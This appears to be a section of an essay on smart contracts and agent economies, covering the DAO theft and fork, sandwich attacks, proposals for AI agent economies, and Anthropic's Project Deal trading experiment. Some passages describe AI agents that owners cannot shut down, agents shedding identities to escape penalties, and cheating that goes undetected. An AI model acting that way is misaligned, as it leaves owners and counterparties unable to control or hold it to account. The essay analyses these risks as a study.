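Neither agent has to trust the other, so the escrow solves the problem of Hume's two farmers for anything recorded on the ledger. It works even if A is far stronger than B, as long as A can't overpower the ledger.

Suppose B is selling a trained model instead. Code can check that a file arrived on time, but it often can't check whether the model is any good. If the contract pays B when A approves and refunds A when A refuses, A does best to refuse even a good model and keep both the model and the money. The contract could instead take 120 coins from A, return 20 if A approves, and keep all 120 if A refuses. A then does best to approve even a useless model, so B has no reason to train a good one. The two agents need an arbitrator they both trust, or some other reason to be honest.

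Code also can't transfer physical possession. A contract can record that A has sold B a data centre, but it can't make A leave. B's coins are safer than its machines, as long as A can't get the secret keys that authorise B's payments. Hu and Rong describe secure chips that hide such keys even from whoever operates the computer, though the operator can still switch the computer off.

### The DAO theft

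In 2016 the company Slock.it launched The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. According to Reijers, Wuisman and Mannan (2018), thousands of investors put in about $150 million within 28 days. The fund's terms stated that its code took precedence over any other description of the fund.

Investors could leave the fund by calling a function named "split", which moved their share into a new fund. The function moved the money before recording the withdrawal. On 17 June Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's creators, announced in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* (2016) that an attacker was calling "split" again from inside the first call. An investor with a share of 10 could collect 10 repeatedly in a single transaction. The attacker took 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, worth about $55 million, or roughly 30% of what the fund had raised.

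Every computer had executed the code correctly. Someone claiming to be the attacker argued in an open letter that the ether was therefore his under the fund's own terms. (The letter may be a fake.)

The code also stopped the attacker from withdrawing the ether from the new fund for about 27 days, which gave the victims time to respond. DuPont (2017) describes how Slock.it, Ethereum's leaders and the currency exchanges used their personal connections to organise a response. They closed the exchanges through which the attacker might have cashed out, and launched counter-attacks. Fortune (2016) reports that a group of friendly hackers called Robin Hood stole some of the money back.

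The final remedy was a *hard fork*, a rule change that older software won't accept, so the ledger splits in two if some people keep using the old version. On 20 July the new software moved about 12 million ether, including what the attacker and the friendly hackers held, into a contract that would repay the investors. Ethereum's existing rules didn't permit this. About 85% of *miners*, who ran the computers that added new entries to the ledger, adopted the change, according to Buterin's *Hard Fork Completed* (2016).

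The remaining miners continued the old ledger as Ethereum Classic. Everyone who had held ether before the split now had coins on both ledgers, as Buterin explained in *Onward from the Hard Fork* (2016). The attacker kept his coins on the old one, and that September he still controlled about 5% of all Ethereum Classic coins.

### Who reversed the theft

The fork resembled punishment by a community. Each miner, exchange and user decided which ledger to use, and most moved to one on which the attacker no longer had his gains. Because a coin is worth only what others will give for it, those gains lost most of their value.

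But a boycott only withholds future trade, while the fork took coins that the ledger already recorded as his. A small group also prepared the fork. Reijers and colleagues report that developers worked out in a closed channel how to get the major exchanges to halt trading. Jeffrey Wilcke, another Ethereum developer, wrote in *To fork or not to fork* (2016) that neither the Ethereum Foundation nor any other single body could make the decision. A vote would set the default in a widely used version of the software, but the developers wrote that software and chose the method of voting. According to Fortune, critics complained that some influential supporters of the fork had their own money in The DAO.

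Reijers and colleagues compare the episode to a state of emergency as understood by the German legal theorist Carl Schmitt, for whom the sovereign is whoever decides that the normal rules no longer apply. They note that Ethereum had no offices such as president or judge, and no rules about who could declare an emergency. *The Societal Implications of Blockchain Technology in the Evolution of Humanity* (2025) describes an emergency intervention by a few influential people, which miners, exchanges and users then ratified by adopting it.

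That description seems right, and it implies that the fork was partly a sovereign act and partly a collective punishment. The developers acted like a sovereign in deciding when to suspend the rules, but they couldn't compel the miners who stayed with Ethereum Classic to join the fork. Their power was closer to that of a constitution in Weingast's account, which gives people a focal point for a joint response.

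This is only partly reassuring for a weak agent. A similar majority could take the coins of an unpopular minority, who would keep them only on a ledger that few others used. The DAO also had many victims, some of them influential. An agent that lost 100 coins to the same kind of bug could hardly expect anyone to split the ledger for it.

### Traders who see your order first

Automated traders can profit from slower ones on Ethereum without finding a bug. Transactions wait, often in public view, before they go onto the ledger, and whoever assembles the next batch decides their order. In a *sandwich attack*, an attacker sees someone's pending trade and places one trade just before it and another just after (University of Illinois, 2025).

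Suppose a smart contract runs an exchange that holds 100 tokens and $10,000, and sets prices so that the product of the two numbers stays at one million. A buyer who pays $1,000 should get 9.1 tokens. An attacker who sees her order buys 9.1 tokens first, also for $1,000, which raises the price. She then gets only 7.6 tokens, and her purchase raises the price further. The attacker sells his tokens for $1,180 and makes $180 before fees. The buyer can limit her loss by specifying the fewest tokens she will accept.

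*SoK* (2026), a survey of profits from transaction ordering, cites an analysis of over 11 million batches of Ethereum transactions. The analysis found $18.41 million in profits from getting ahead of other people's trades.

Many traders now hide their orders by sending them through private channels, but *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) confirms 2,932 sandwich attacks on such orders in November and December 2024. The victims lost $409,237, about $131 per transaction, and the attackers made $293,786, about $100 per attack. A few operators dominated, apparently because the attacks require sophisticated equipment and good access to the market.

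Hiding orders works better on some other networks. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) used data from January to September 2025 to study networks built on top of Ethereum that keep pending trades private. Most of the apparent sandwich attacks weren't genuine, and the median profit was close to zero.

Individual estimates can be very wrong. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy* examines a case in which a tracking website reported a loss of $2.36 million. The victim had lost about $113, but the website had priced a nearly worthless token at about $5 billion.

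On Solana, another blockchain, sandwich attacks fell sharply after developers improved the code so that each order reaches fewer of the computers that could exploit it. In Blockworks' *Solana sandwich attacks ‘way down’*, the developer Max Resnick credits this change rather than blacklists, since a banned attacker may be able to return under a new identity.

Much like the strong agents in the jungle model, these attackers take what the rules let them take. Reputation hardly restrains them, because they can change their names and their victims don't choose to deal with them. Slower traders have done better by hiding their orders and limiting the price they will accept. Both defences depend on knowing how the attack works, so they may not help against an agent that finds a new attack.

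### Designs for agent economies

Several proposals would build whole economies for AI agents on such tools. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes that agents write the working rules as smart contracts, software carries them out, and humans settle disputes. Agents would deposit a stake when they register, and the payment for each job would stay in escrow until the work passed a check. Software would check work that has one exact answer, while several agents would repeat valuable jobs and compare results. An agent's record would raise or lower its pay by up to 25%.

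A stake deters cheating only if the system catches cheats often enough, as with the punishments in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town. If the system catches 80% of cheats, a stake of 50 deters an agent from cheating for a gain of 30. If it catches a more capable agent only 10% of the time, deterring that agent from cheating for the same gain takes a stake of more than 300. The agent's human owner bears the penalties. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that their design has no defence left if the human judges are compromised and most of the agents are hostile.

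An agent might also escape its penalties by changing its identity while keeping its money and skills. In *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web*, Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose tying each agent's record to a credential it can't transfer. They also propose arbitration, insurance, and a way for rulings to follow an agent from one platform to another.

*How to Count AIs*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, addresses the problem of copies by proposing the "A-corp", a company that AIs run and identifiable humans own. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and it could act only by using its own digital certificate. The AIs in charge would want to share the certificate only with AIs that have the same goals, because others might spend the company's assets on something else. Each A-corp should therefore come to behave like a single agent that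 a court can punish, however many copies run it. Arbel and colleagues think the law would have to require A-corps, because voluntary adoption won't be enough.

Parts of these economies already exist. Smart contracts and secure chips are in use, and some AI agents hold their own keys and money. Hu and Rong describe Spore.fun, a platform where agents can create new agents and the people who launched them can't unilaterally shut them down. Penalising owners works badly for such agents, because fining someone who can't control an agent won't change what it does.

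The complete systems are still at the design stage. Ruan and Zhang registered hypotheses for an experiment with 50 to 1,000 agents but had not yet chosen its main language model. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), Ruan illustrates a larger version with a hypothetical international payment. Both researchers belong to the NetX Foundation, whose planned agent economy would use its own digital currency, so they have a stake in the idea. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested a shared record with software-enforced rules, but only in a simulated town.

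### Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic let AI agents trade its employees' belongings (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Each of the 69 volunteers got a budget of $100. The AI model Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Their agents then posted offers and haggled on the company's messaging system for a week without consulting them.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each volunteer had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. The volunteers learned which version would count only after answering a survey. The version that counted was one of the all-Opus markets. Its agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then exchanged the goods.

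In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus made about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. Comparing sales of the same items across all four markets, Anthropic estimates that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

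The volunteers hardly noticed the difference between the models. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively did not significantly change its prices.

This experiment is the most direct evidence here on how stronger AI agents treat weaker ones when they trade real goods. But nobody carried out the deals from the mixed markets, so it tested how unequal agents bargain, not whether they keep their agreements. Losses were also small because a Haiku agent could refuse a bad offer and its owner would keep the bike. A person who trades through a weaker agent every day might still lose a great deal without noticing.

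### Who stands behind the code

All of these agents operated under courts, companies and human owners. The exchanges that shut out The DAO's attacker were businesses with legal duties and customers to keep. A volunteer in Project Deal who refused to hand over a snowboard would have had to explain the refusal to a colleague, and perhaps to their employer. This evidence therefore shows how the tools work, but it doesn't show how agents would behave without a sovereign.

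States also protect the computers that keep the ledgers. An agent that controlled enough of a network's computing power could rewrite recent entries to capture the profits in them. *SoK* lists this as a "time-bandit" attack. If agent A could seize most of those computers by force, B's coins would be as vulnerable as B's data centre.
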